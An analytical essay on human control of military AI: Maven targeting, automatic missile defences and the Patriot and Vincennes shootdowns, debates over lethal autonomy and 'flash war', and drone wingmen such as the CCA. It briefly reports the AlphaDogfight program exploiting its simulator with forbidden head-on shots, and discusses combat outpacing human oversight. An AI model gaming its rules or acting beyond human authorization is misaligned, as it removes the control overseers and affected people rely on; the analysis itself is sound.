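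The military's records also contain little about targets that officers wrongly dismissed or that the software never marked, because damage assessments cover only targets that were approved and struck. As Maven replaces older systems, fewer units remain for comparison. Scarlet Dragon is a better place for a test because the organizers know what every practice target is. The Army could give some cells the full system and others the same data without the software's labels, then compare their wrong strikes, missed targets, time and staffing.

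## Automatic defences and the pressure of speed

An officer using Maven can usually take longer over a target, even if his superiors want him to work faster, but the crew of a ship under missile attack must respond before the missile hits. This lack of time is the strongest argument for letting a machine fire without a person's approval, and the US Navy had accepted that argument long before Robert Work's speeches.

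The argument is that a human veto does more harm than good once the time to respond becomes short enough. A person who must approve each shot may stop a wrong one, but the delay uses up time the defending missile needs. As the deadline shortens, the person is less likely to notice a mistake and more likely to hold up a shot that should already have been fired.

### Forty-nine seconds

In his California interview, transcribed by the U.S. Department of Defense, Work gave the example of missiles "coming screaming in at you at Mach 6." He gave no detection range, and the time available to respond depends heavily on it.

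Suppose a ship's radar first detects a Mach 6 missile at 100 kilometers. Sound travels at about 340 meters a second near sea level, so the missile covers about 2.04 kilometers a second and will arrive in 100 ÷ 2.04, or about 49 seconds.

The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the ship needs to hit the missile at least 10 kilometers away. The missile reaches that point after 90 ÷ 2.04 = 44 seconds. An interceptor averaging 1 kilometer a second takes 10 seconds to get there, so it must launch by the 34th second. If the radar and computer need 5 seconds to establish a track and classify the object, that leaves a person 29 seconds.

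| Detection range | Time to impact | Latest launch after detection | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 98 seconds | 83 seconds | 78 seconds |
| 100 km | 49 seconds | 34 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 40 km | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | None |

The interceptor's speed and the 5-second delay are illustrative assumptions. The last row is a harsh case. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles until they are about that close, but few missiles could reach Mach 6 in the dense air near the sea. At Mach 2.5, a missile detected at 40 kilometers would leave the crew about 20 seconds.

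The number of incoming missiles can matter as much as their speed. Twenty or thirty seconds is long enough to approve one shot, but if eight missiles arrive together, 29 seconds leaves less than four seconds for each. According to *Appropriate autonomy* in Armed Forces Journal, Patriot and Aegis have fully autonomous modes because a salvo can exceed what people can handle.

The value of crew approval also depends on how many alarms are real. Suppose a crew would stop half of the machine's wrong shots, but waiting for the crew would let through 5 percent of the real missiles, and that losing a friendly aircraft is as bad as a hit on the ship. If 99 out of 100 alarms are real, as might happen during a raid, approval prevents half a wrong shot on average and lets in about five missiles, so it does more harm than good. If only 10 are real, as might happen in a sky full of friendly aircraft, approval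 prevents 45 wrong shots and lets in half a missile, which makes it well worth the delay.

People who invoke speed often don't distinguish between the claims that machines react faster, that the faster side wins, and that removing the person reduces the total harm from mistakes. The timeline is good evidence that machines react faster, but not that the faster side wins a war. The example with 100 alarms shows that removing the person can reduce or increase the harm.

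### What Work was willing to hand over

On 8 December 2015, Work told the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, that there would be times when you must "turn over your fate to the learning machine." He limited this to cases where human reactions are too slow, "specifically in cyber defense, electronic warfare [and] large-density missile raids." The trade outlet Inside Defense reported the remarks in an article that a member of an aviation forum reposted in the thread *CSBA "Third Offset" paper*.

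He named the same areas two months later in Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech*. This time he drew a comparison with a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision, leaving the driver "out of the loop" for a few seconds. Yet in the same interview he said it would be critical to always keep a human in the loop. He seems to have meant that a person sets limits in advance on how much the machine may do on its own. Aegis works this way. When a heavy raid approaches a carrier group, the crew switches to the automatic setting, and the machine selects which threats to engage and how many missiles to fire. The crew decides that the ships are under attack, but nobody judges each missile.

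The consequences of a mistake differ a lot among Work's three areas. An automatic system may respond to jamming by simply changing radio frequency, or to a cyber attack by erasing malware. Errors there could disrupt American networks but would seldom kill anyone directly. A missile defense fires live weapons into a sky that may hold friendly aircraft or airliners, so automating it needs a better justification than reaction time alone.

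Aegis, like Iron Dome, follows rules that engineers wrote. Its record is a reason to trust fixed rules in a narrow job, but it doesn't show that a system which changes its own behavior would be safe in the same job.

### The Terminator conundrum

In January 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed what he called the "terminator conundrum" in an interview transcribed in Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016). He asked how the owners of a weapon that can kill and has an intelligence of its own would know with certainty what it was going to do.

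The moderator, Michael O'Hanlon, suggested that a sea mine that explodes when it hears a certain sound was already an early version. Selva disagreed, calling such weapons "robotic, but not intelligent," because engineers write the signature into the mine's code and test the mine until they know precisely how it will behave. He contrasted this with telling a weapon to learn the signature for itself. He would let a weapon do that and identify a target, but would require a human to decide whether to attack.

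An Aegis ship in automatic mode isn't a Terminator by Selva's test, although Directive 3000.09 counts its weapons as autonomous. Selva worried more about predictability than speed. He also worried about rivals, and Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016) quoted him asking, "Where do we want to cross that line, and who crosses that first?"

Selva spoke about the problem again in Washington that August. Scientists estimated that a weapon that could decide whom to kill and when was about ten years away, but the American military had already decided it didn't want to fight that way, according to *US Won't Use 'Terminator' That Makes Lethal Decisions* (2016). Selva favored examining which laws might stop anyone from building such a weapon, but he expected that "there will be violators," the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'* reported. By October 2018, briefing slides by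 Scharre (2018) stated that the basic technology for weapons that hunt and attack targets on their own already existed.

The slides also quote Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, who in August 2016 drew a different conclusion from the same worry. "Others are going to do it," he said, and the United States would be at a fundamental disadvantage if it didn't. Two months later, Defense Secretary Ash Carter promised that a human being would always be in charge of the decision to use force, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomy Should Be Fully Integrated, Carefully Limited* reported. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, Scharre repeated Work's question about what the United States would do if its rivals adopted "Terminators" that decided badly but more quickly.

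On 18 July 2017, Senator Gary Peters asked Selva about Russian plans for weapons that use neural networks to choose targets. Selva predicted a "raucous debate" in the Pentagon and said he wanted to keep humans in the decision to take a life, because American forces take their values to war and the law requires proportionate and discriminate attacks. He added that the United States should still study such weapons to find and exploit their weaknesses.

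Reports of this testimony made Selva sound more divided than he was. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva* (2017) said he had called Kendall's argument "very compelling." The Senate Armed Services Committee transcript shows that he used those words in his previous answer, about how AI could improve the speed and accuracy of command and control, particularly where machines deal with other machines in space and cyberspace. He did not mention Kendall in the exchange.

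Kendall's argument treats attack and defense alike, which weakens it. If a rival fields fast autonomous missiles, the United States needs defenses fast enough to stop them, and Work's exception already allowed those. That doesn't mean American forces must also stop deciding which targets to attack. A rival whose machines make bad decisions will also waste weapons on decoys and hit its own side. But bad decisions might not matter much to a rival with thousands of cheap drones and little concern for civilians, and in that case Work's question is hard to answer.

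### Hyperwar

Some writers expect combat with little human decision-making to become the norm. In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in a naval journal. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) described its scenes of autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes Allen and Husain's definition of hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts. They expected this to make responses almost instantaneous.

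In a later extract, Husain and Allen predicted that AI would minimize human decision-making in the vast majority of the processes war requires. They based this on a combination of technologies, including computer vision, powerful small computers near the front, fast networks and swarms.

Husain had a commercial interest in the forecast. Work later acquired one by joining the advisory board of SparkCognition's government business, according to Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021). In the Axios interview, he said that handling huge amounts of battlefield data would "take out some of the uncertainty around war."

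Scharre also takes a similar future seriously, but he dreads it. He told 80,000 Hours that some Chinese scholars call it a "battlefield singularity," a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. He thought it might be several decades away. Today machines control only a narrow part of war, mainly defense against missiles and rockets, and he imagined that part growing until swarms of thousands of drones fought along a whole front. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but can't direct the play.

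Scharre's main fear is a "flash war," similar to the flash crashes in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently. War has no equivalent, and Scharre admitted he didn't know how to limit its speed. He also thought people handle vague orders better than machines do. A commander in a crisis can tell an officer to defend himself but not to start a war, and the officer will understand roughly what that means, while a machine may not.

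Faster decisions help more in some kinds of fighting than in others. A cruise missile flying at 880 kilometers an hour takes 68 minutes to reach a target 1,000 kilometers away. If software cuts a ten-minute decision to fire to almost nothing, the whole attack takes 68 minutes instead of 78, a saving of about 13 percent. In a last-ditch defense against an incoming missile, the decision can take up most of the available time. In operations that depend on moving ships or fueling armies, a faster decision may only mean a longer wait for everything else.

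Work made part of this point himself in January 2017, when he told Joint Force Quarterly that the aim was "not just about making faster decisions" but about achieving effects on the battlefield faster. His *Algorithmic Warfare And Human-Machine Collaborative Battle Networks* is also cautious about the larger claim, reporting that the strategy's framers thought revolutionary results "might" follow if AI let American battle networks operate faster.

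An enemy can also exploit an automatic reaction. If a defense fires at everything that looks like a missile, cheap decoys can empty its launchers, and a more cunning opponent could provoke it into shooting at something he wants hit. A slower commander might notice the pattern. Scharre also objects that armies can choose how they adopt a technology, and that using it well has usually mattered more than having it first. But he also thought that results in battle would ultimately decide the matter, and if faster machines start winning, restraint will become much harder.

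### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

The best evidence on whether removing people reduces mistakes comes from defenses that already fire automatically or almost automatically. Two accidents with Patriot, the US Army's air defense missile, happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry reported that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed the computer and fired. It blamed overly broad classification rules, the firing rules, weak training and the crew's lack of communications equipment to check with other units. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed.

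On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. By Scharre's later account, a commander told a battery only to ready its launchers, but the system was set to fire automatically and did so once they were ready.

In 2005, a Defense Science Board panel blamed poor identification signals, poor information sharing between units, and Patriot's largely automatic operation, in which operators were trained to trust the software. The panel also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which the great majority of alarms would be real. The Army instead used the system where real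 targets were so rare that even a very small error rate was likely to kill someone.

Scharre blamed the losses on "a complex mix of human and machine failures" in his foreword to CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a report by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* used the same losses to argue that automation may reduce human error but also introduces new kinds of mistake. Taking a Tornado for a missile is an example, since a pilot who saw the aircraft wouldn't make that error.

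The Patriot crew could have vetoed the shot at the Tornado but approved it, which counts against the idea that any person in the loop is a safeguard. But removing the crew would only have produced the same shot faster. They had twice as long as the 29 seconds in the example above, but their only source of information was the computer, which was wrong. A phone line to another unit might have helped them more than an extra minute.

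The Navy used a similar system, Aegis, differently. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Aegis with Patriot and concludes that organizations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on doctrine, training and certification. It also warns that accidents can still happen even when such precautions succeed, particularly when operators are under stress.

### The airliner that was climbing

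The best argument for removing people from automatic defences is the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, but the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it climbing on a normal commercial route. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked and blamed the crew's misreading on stress and their expectation of an attack.

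About seven minutes passed between the airliner's takeoff and the shot, and the ship's crew radioed several warnings. The disaster shows that people can be wrong when the machine's data is right, but not that they are too slow. Officers on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, watched the same aircraft and judged that it wasn't a threat, which suggests that another crew could have got it right.

It is less clear that an automatic system would have held its fire. Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude but had not identified it as an airliner. Under rules to engage any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching after warnings, it could have fired even with accurate data.

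Design also contributed, because the ship's large displays didn't show altitude. Someone had to read it from a small console and call it out during a battle. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to how the military had developed and bought its software years earlier. It does the same for the USS John McCain's 2017 collision with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The Navy's own review criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

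If errors of this kind begin in development, hurrying new systems into service could produce more of them. The Secretary of War has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed," which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in April 2026. An incoming missile may leave a ship's crew only 20 seconds to shoot, but it doesn't limit the time available to test the software beforehand.

### Rockets and mortars

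Defenses against rockets and mortars face an easier version of the problem. C-RAM, the gun that Scharre cited as a model centaur, finds, tracks and aims at an incoming round by itself, but a person must authorize it to fire, mainly to make sure it won't hit a friendly aircraft. A mortar round follows a predictable arc and may be in the air for 20 seconds or more. The operator can make this one check quickly, sometimes with information the gun's radar lacks. Without a count of how often operators refuse, though, it's hard to know whether they prevent accidents or approve everything.

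Iron Dome, the Israeli rocket defense, leaves less to its human operators. Work said in his December 2015 speech that it "essentially takes over." A mistake by the system usually means a wasted interceptor or a missed rocket, and rockets fired in a steep arc from known areas look very little like airliners. Its success is evidence for delegating a job to a machine when the targets are distinctive and the rules are simple. It offers little evidence about crowded skies, or about attack, where a mistake can mean striking the wrong building.

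### Moving the decision earlier

People make many fatal mistakes without automation. CNA (2018), a research organization that works for the US military, reported that friendly fire caused 17 percent of American casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. It also described a helicopter crew that aimed at a convoy carrying women and children because the crew thought they were preventing an attack. CNA concluded that requiring a person to approve each trigger pull wouldn't eliminate the risk to civilians.

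This doesn't prove that machines would make fewer mistakes. Nobody has compared automatic and human-approved defenses under the same wartime conditions, and a count of mistakes has to include enemy missiles that get through as well as friendly aircraft shot down. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argued that the commonly feared problems with autonomous weapons pose little real risk of civilian deaths or friendly fire, because a weapon is only one part of a larger process for using force. The Patriot losses suggest that this is too optimistic, since much of that larger process failed too.

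CNA's more useful finding was that the military did better by giving operators fewer decisions to make under pressure. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures so that staff did more of the work of protecting civilians while planning an operation. Air defenders can similarly route friendly aircraft away from the batteries, test identification signals before takeoff, and agree on what would justify switching to automatic fire. They have hours to make these decisions if they do so before a missile is launched.

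## Crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together

The armed services call flying crewed and uncrewed aircraft together manned-unmanned teaming, or MUM-T. Only a radio link connects the person to the machine, whereas the crew of an Aegis ship works a few steps from the computer it supervises. The person's part in the fight therefore depends on what the link carries. One of Robert Work's examples in 2015 was the Army's pairing of the Apache attack helicopter with the Gray Eagle, a drone that can fly for about a day carrying a camera, a laser for marking targets and up to four Hellfire missiles.

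### The Apache and the Gray Eagle

NATO grades such links by their level of interoperability. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | What the helicopter crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | See the drone's pictures after another station has relayed them |
| 2 | Receive the pictures directly from the drone |
| 3 | Control the drone's payload, such as its camera |
| 4 | Direct the drone's flight, apart from takeoff and landing |
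| 5 | Launch and land it as well |

The scale measures how much control the crew has over the drone, not how autonomous the drone is. Apache crews began at level 2, with a video kit that the Army added to older helicopters. The newer AH-64E, which first deployed to Afghanistan in 2014, can work with a Gray Eagle drone at level 4. At that level, the crew sets a route and the drone's autopilot follows it, while soldiers at a ground station handle takeoff and landing.

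In a typical attack, the Gray Eagle circles several kilometers up and finds a vehicle. The drone's video appears on a screen in an Apache hovering behind a hill. The crew decides whether the vehicle is a target, and either the crew or the ground operators hold the drone's laser on it. The Apache fires a Hellfire over the hill, and the missile homes in on the reflected laser light. Without the drone, the helicopter would have to come out from behind the hill to look.

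The Army had good reason to want this. In March 2003, Iraqi ground fire damaged most of the roughly 30 Apaches on a raid near Karbala and brought one down. But the height that lets a drone see over hills also exposes it to radar. Over smooth ground, a radar has a clear line to an aircraft out to about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in meters. A radar on a 10-meter mast has a clear line to a helicopter at 30 meters out to about 36 kilometers, and to a drone at 4,500 meters out to about 290. Few radars are powerful enough to detect a drone that far away, but the drone still loses the protection that the ground gives a low-flying helicopter.

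This hardly mattered in Iraq and Afghanistan, where insurgents had no radar-guided missiles, but it matters a lot against a better-armed enemy. In April 2025 the Associated Press reported that Houthi forces in Yemen had shot down seven Reapers, a larger drone from the Gray Eagle's manufacturer, in less than six weeks. A helicopter crew that loses the drone it relies on for its view has to use its own sensors, and it may already have flown somewhere it would not have gone without the drone.

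Teaming also adds to the crew's work. An Apache has a pilot and a copilot-gunner, who already runs the helicopter's sensors and most of its weapons. At level 2 he has one more picture to watch, at level 3 a second camera to aim, and at level 4 a second aircraft to manage. A crew can avoid much of this by leaving the drone to its ground operators and asking them by radio to move the camera. So the highest level isn't always the most useful, particularly when the helicopter is under fire.

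Army demonstrations, such as a large one in Utah in 2011, showed that helicopters, drones and ground troops could share video, and deployments showed that crews could use it in combat. Neither shows clearly how much better helicopters and drones fought together, because the units with the best links served in different years and places from those without them.

In the mid-2010s the Army relied on teaming enough to retire its Kiowa scout helicopters and give their job to Apaches working with a smaller drone, the Shadow. It retired the Shadow in 2024. On 1 May 2025, the Army's secretary and chief of staff announced in a letter to soldiers that they would stop buying "obsolete" drones like the Gray Eagle. They also cut the older AH-64D and one air cavalry squadron from each active combat aviation brigade. Gray Eagles already in service could still fly with the AH-64E, but the Army was no longer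 investing in the pair, which Work had held up as a model ten years earlier. It turned instead to "launched effects," small drones that a helicopter or a truck can release to scout, jam or strike. The Army has kept the idea of teaming, but with drones cheap enough to lose instead of an expensive one that an enemy could easily see.

The Navy pairs the P-8 patrol aircraft, which can attack submarines, with the Triton drone. Defense.info's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2020) describes the two as a single source of information for the wider fleet.

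### Drones with crewed wingmen in 1944

*Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Macak and Jensen, 2017) contrasts the claims for the Third Offset strategy with a history that makes the Army's experience look less novel. Macak, a Marine officer, and Jensen, a professor at Marine Corps University, pointed out that on 27 September 1944 a US Navy TDR-1 assault drone destroyed a Japanese antiaircraft battery on Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. Crewed aircraft controlled the drones from six to eight miles away, beyond most of the defensive fire. The Navy had ordered 1,000 drones and 162 crewed aircraft for eighteen squadrons, and sent 50 of the drones to the Pacific. In strikes that September and October, 29 of 46 drones (63 percent) hit their targets.

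The Navy cancelled the program a month after the first strike. Macak and Jensen blamed poor communication between the drones' developers and the commanders who might have used them, who were busy with the war and knew little about the drones before they arrived. They concluded that a new technology needs its own tactics, organizations and advocates. A simpler explanation, consistent with their account, is that crewed aircraft were already winning in the Pacific. A drone that hits 63 percent of the time may not be worth a new organization if ordinary bombers can do the job with tolerable losses.

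Pairing crewed and uncrewed aircraft is an old idea, and so is the advantage the Air Force now claims for it, that the crew stays out of range while the drone takes the risk. But the TDR-1 depended on a person watching its television picture and guiding it to the target. In Paul Scharre's later terms, that person was an essential operator. If each drone needs one person's full attention, adding drones means adding people. After 2015, software began to do the flying, which might let one person lead several aircraft.

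### Teaching software to fly

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between eight teams' programs flying simulated F-16s. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, identified only by his call sign, Banger, 5–0. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program fights an enormous number of simulated battles and learns to favor the behavior that scores well.

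The simulator gave the program large advantages. The program always had its opponent's exact position, while a real aircraft has to work this out from imperfect sensors and a real pilot often loses sight of the enemy. The fights were one against one and used only guns. The program also took head-on shots at close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. A simulated crash does no damage, so the program had little reason to be cautious. Banger had one advantage over a pilot in the air, since he did not have to endure the forces of a hard turn. The score is good evidence that software can outfly a skilled person when it has perfect information, but it is weak evidence about air combat in general. It provides no evidence about teams, because nobody flew with the program.

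The next step used a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had converted for testing. In 2023 it flew close-range dogfights under AI control against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. DARPA said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the safety pilots aboard the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. It did not say who won, but the flights tested whether the software could fly aggressively and still obey safety rules. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, by then Air Force secretary, rode in the aircraft as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour, according to Copp's (2024) *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*.

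Test aircraft like the X-62A have usually received simulated sensor data, which lets engineers control the data the software receives. Real sensor data is noisy and incomplete, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. In April 2026 the Air Force tested the X-62A with live data from an infrared sensor, which tracked a T-38 jet by its heat. An AI agent used the data to steer the aircraft into position for an intercept. The agent did this 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

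That only partly deals with one of the simulator's main advantages. Lockheed Martin called the agent reliable but gave the number of intercepts without the number of attempts, and a T-38 is a trainer, not a modern fighter trying to avoid detection. The U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel set of flights that tested stricter safety rules, which stop an aircraft from crossing limits its users have set. Those rules may matter as much to a pilot as the software's skill, because a wingman flying close by must be predictable before its skill is useful.

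Two other projects turned these abilities into something closer to a wingman. Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory program, aimed to build an autonomy system that engineers could move from one drone to another. In 2021 the system flew on two quite different aircraft, Kratos's Mako and General Atomics' larger MQ-20 Avenger. It had to do most of what a wingman does, including following commands, avoiding obstacles and staying inside assigned airspace, but it did not have to win a dogfight.

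Australia went further toward a complete aircraft with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing built there with the Royal Australian Air Force and first flew in 2021. In December 2025 a Ghost Bat destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. It worked with a crewed F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft, whose crew oversaw the engagement. This is the most complete public test of a mixed formation because the aircraft shared targeting data and the missile hit a real target, but it was a single planned shot at an unarmed drone.

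### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The American version is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet-powered drone meant to fly beside fighters such as the F-35 and the planned F-47. General Atomics and Anduril are building the first batch, the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury respectively. Test versions have a Y in front of the name. The Vengeance first flew in August 2025 and the Fury in October 2025. The Air Force paused flights of the General Atomics aircraft in 2026 after one crashed, then resumed them, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026).

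On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril, four months ahead of schedule. *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the combined initial order at 150 or more aircraft by the end of the decade. In September the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, raised the ambition to at least 500 by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base*). The long-term goal is about 1,000. Going from 150 aircraft at the end of 2029 to 500 at the end of 2032 would take about ten a month. General Atomics says it is on track for six a month, so the plan is feasible if Anduril can build four.

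Funding is less certain. For fiscal 2027 the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCAs, $1.37 billion to develop them further, and $150 million toward the following year's purchases. It has not disclosed what the June contracts are worth or how many aircraft each company will build. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026), the company was still building its aircraft at its own expense at the end of November while it waited for government funding.

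The Air Force buys its uncrewed aircraft separately from the software that flies them. It owns a common set of technical standards so that software written for one aircraft can run on another. In February 2026, software from Collins Aerospace flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a ground operator gave commands, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026). Collins and Shield AI were the first two software suppliers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Since June, six companies have been eligible to sell autonomy software for the program, and three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) are competing in two six-month rounds. The Air Force expects to name a main supplier by summer 2027 and will pay the full license fee only if the software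 is useful in combat, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

This arrangement protects the Air Force from depending on one company and allows improvements without a new aircraft. But it makes things harder for pilots, who, like the 2005 freestyle chess winners, have to learn when not to trust their software. A pilot who has learned how one company's software behaves will have to start again if the Air Force replaces it, and might have to after a large update.

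It is also odd that the Air Force committed to production in June, when neither aircraft had fired a missile, no F-22 pilot had directed either aircraft in flight, and the choice of software was a year away. Work had wanted the Pentagon to test his ideas before buying much. In June the Air Force had plenty of evidence that the aircraft could fly, but much less that they would make a formation of fighters better.

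### How many drones can one pilot lead?

The Air Force plans to pair 1,000 CCAs with 500 crewed fighters, or two per fighter, according to New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*. Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon veteran whom Work cited, had imagined four, and the tests so far have used one.

In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, a stand-in for the CCA, using a tablet in the cockpit. The F-22 has a single seat, so the pilot did alone what an Apache crew divides between two people. A General Atomics executive later said that managing a tablet while flying a jet and working its weapons is really hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. In a second test, in February 2026, the autonomy software ran on the F-22 and the pilot used a new control interface. The drone flew between set points, patrolled and simulated attacks.

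The first such test with a CCA came in October 2026. In *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, Stassis (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level orders, which software on the drone turned into maneuvers. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* adds that the Air Force did not disclose the maneuvers, the combat tasks or the software. The Air Force also gave no measure of the pilot's workload, such as how long he looked away from his own displays.

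A rough calculation shows why that measure matters. If each drone needs a ten-second decision from the pilot once a minute, one drone takes up a sixth of his time and four take up two-thirds. If better software needs a decision only every three minutes, four drones take up less than a quarter. So the number of drones a pilot can lead depends mostly on how often they need him. But a pilot who gets a request from a drone only every three minutes also knows less about what it is doing and is less likely to notice a mistake. The requests also won't be evenly spaced in a fight, because all four drones are likely to need him at the same moment, when he is busiest himself.

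The choice of the F-22 makes the problem harder. The Air Force wants it to be the first fighter to work with CCAs because both are meant for air-to-air combat. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* notes that the F-22 has older communications than the F-35 and that its pilots strictly limit radio and radar emissions to stay hidden. Directing drones conflicts with that practice because every order is a transmission. The Marine Corps has already flown the F-35B with the XQ-58A drone in tests of attacks on air defenses.

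### Who gives the order to fire

Under the Air Force's stated rule, CCAs will not use weapons autonomously, and the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator" (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, 2026). The operator is also supposed to keep command of the aircraft at all times, which will be hard to guarantee if an enemy jams the link.

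In a test announced on 15 July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a virtual target. An Air Force spokesperson called the missile inert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Anduril's software searched for the target, locked on and worked out the intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile (New Atlas, *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*). A person therefore supervised the flying (on the loop) and approved the shot (in the loop). In November the YFQ-42A also fired an AIM-120, from an internal bay, where a missile adds less to the aircraft's radar signature (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

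The United States has no general ban on autonomous weapon release, although New Atlas attributed the human order to an American protocol that forbids it. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, subject to review. The restriction on CCAs is the program's own, so the Air Force could relax it without changing the Pentagon's policy.

The Air Force might not need to relax its rule. In the same July announcement, General Dale White, who manages the program, said CCAs could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." If this means a person approves each target and the software does the rest, it matches the test. But a pilot could also set the parameters as a sector of sky and a type of aircraft, then let the drone find and shoot whatever fits, as in one of the tasks Work listed for Kaminski's wingmen. The rule is clear only if a person has to approve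 each target.

The July test also raises the question of whether a crewed fighter is needed. If a supervisor on the ground can authorize the shot, no pilot has to be nearby to make that decision. In the Ghost Bat test, the person in that role sat in a radar aircraft. The best reasons to put the decision in a fighter are that a short link is harder to jam than a long one and that the pilot may see something the drone's sensors don't. Both are plausible, but both depend on the fighter being close enough to the enemy to be at risk.

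### Does the mixed formation fight better?

A fair test would compare forces that cost the same. New Atlas reports an estimate that a drone wingman will cost about a third as much as a conventional fighter. The three forces below cost the same if one fighter costs as much as three drones. The comparison also assumes that a fighter carries four medium-range missiles and leads two drones with two missiles each.

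| Force | Aircraft | Pilots at risk | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fighters | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 fighters and 6 drones | 9 | 3 | 24 |
| 15 drones | 15 | 0 | 30 |

The mixed force has nearly twice as many aircraft as the crewed one and a fifth more missiles, with two fewer pilots in danger. Its missile advantage disappears if the drones' shots are only two-thirds as likely to hit as the fighters', since 12 missiles from the fighters plus two-thirds of 12 from the drones equals 20. The drones may still be worth having as decoys or forward sensors. But by the same arithmetic, the force with no fighters is better still, provided the drones can fight well under distant supervision. The case for the mixed formation therefore needs evidence that the drones are good enough to be worth their price but not so good that the fighters are unnecessary.

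Simulations provide some evidence. In a 2023 wargame by the Mitchell Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a stronger Air Force, experienced planners used drones like these in an imagined war with China, largely to fly ahead of crewed aircraft and disrupt the enemy's defenses. The game shows what the planners thought drones would be good for, but whether the drones would survive long enough to do it depends on the game's assumptions. AlphaDogfight produced a real score but did not test humans and machines working as a team, so it bears only on the third row of the table, and only for gunfights.

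Flight tests have shown that software can fly a fighter, follow a pilot's orders and launch a missile after a person approves. They have not yet shown that a mixed formation gives an advantage in combat. An obvious test would send the same pilots against the same opponents twice, once with drones and once with the extra fighters that the money would have bought. A third force, made up of drones under a supervisor on the ground, would face those opponents too. The test would have to include jamming and opponents who know what the drones are likely to do.

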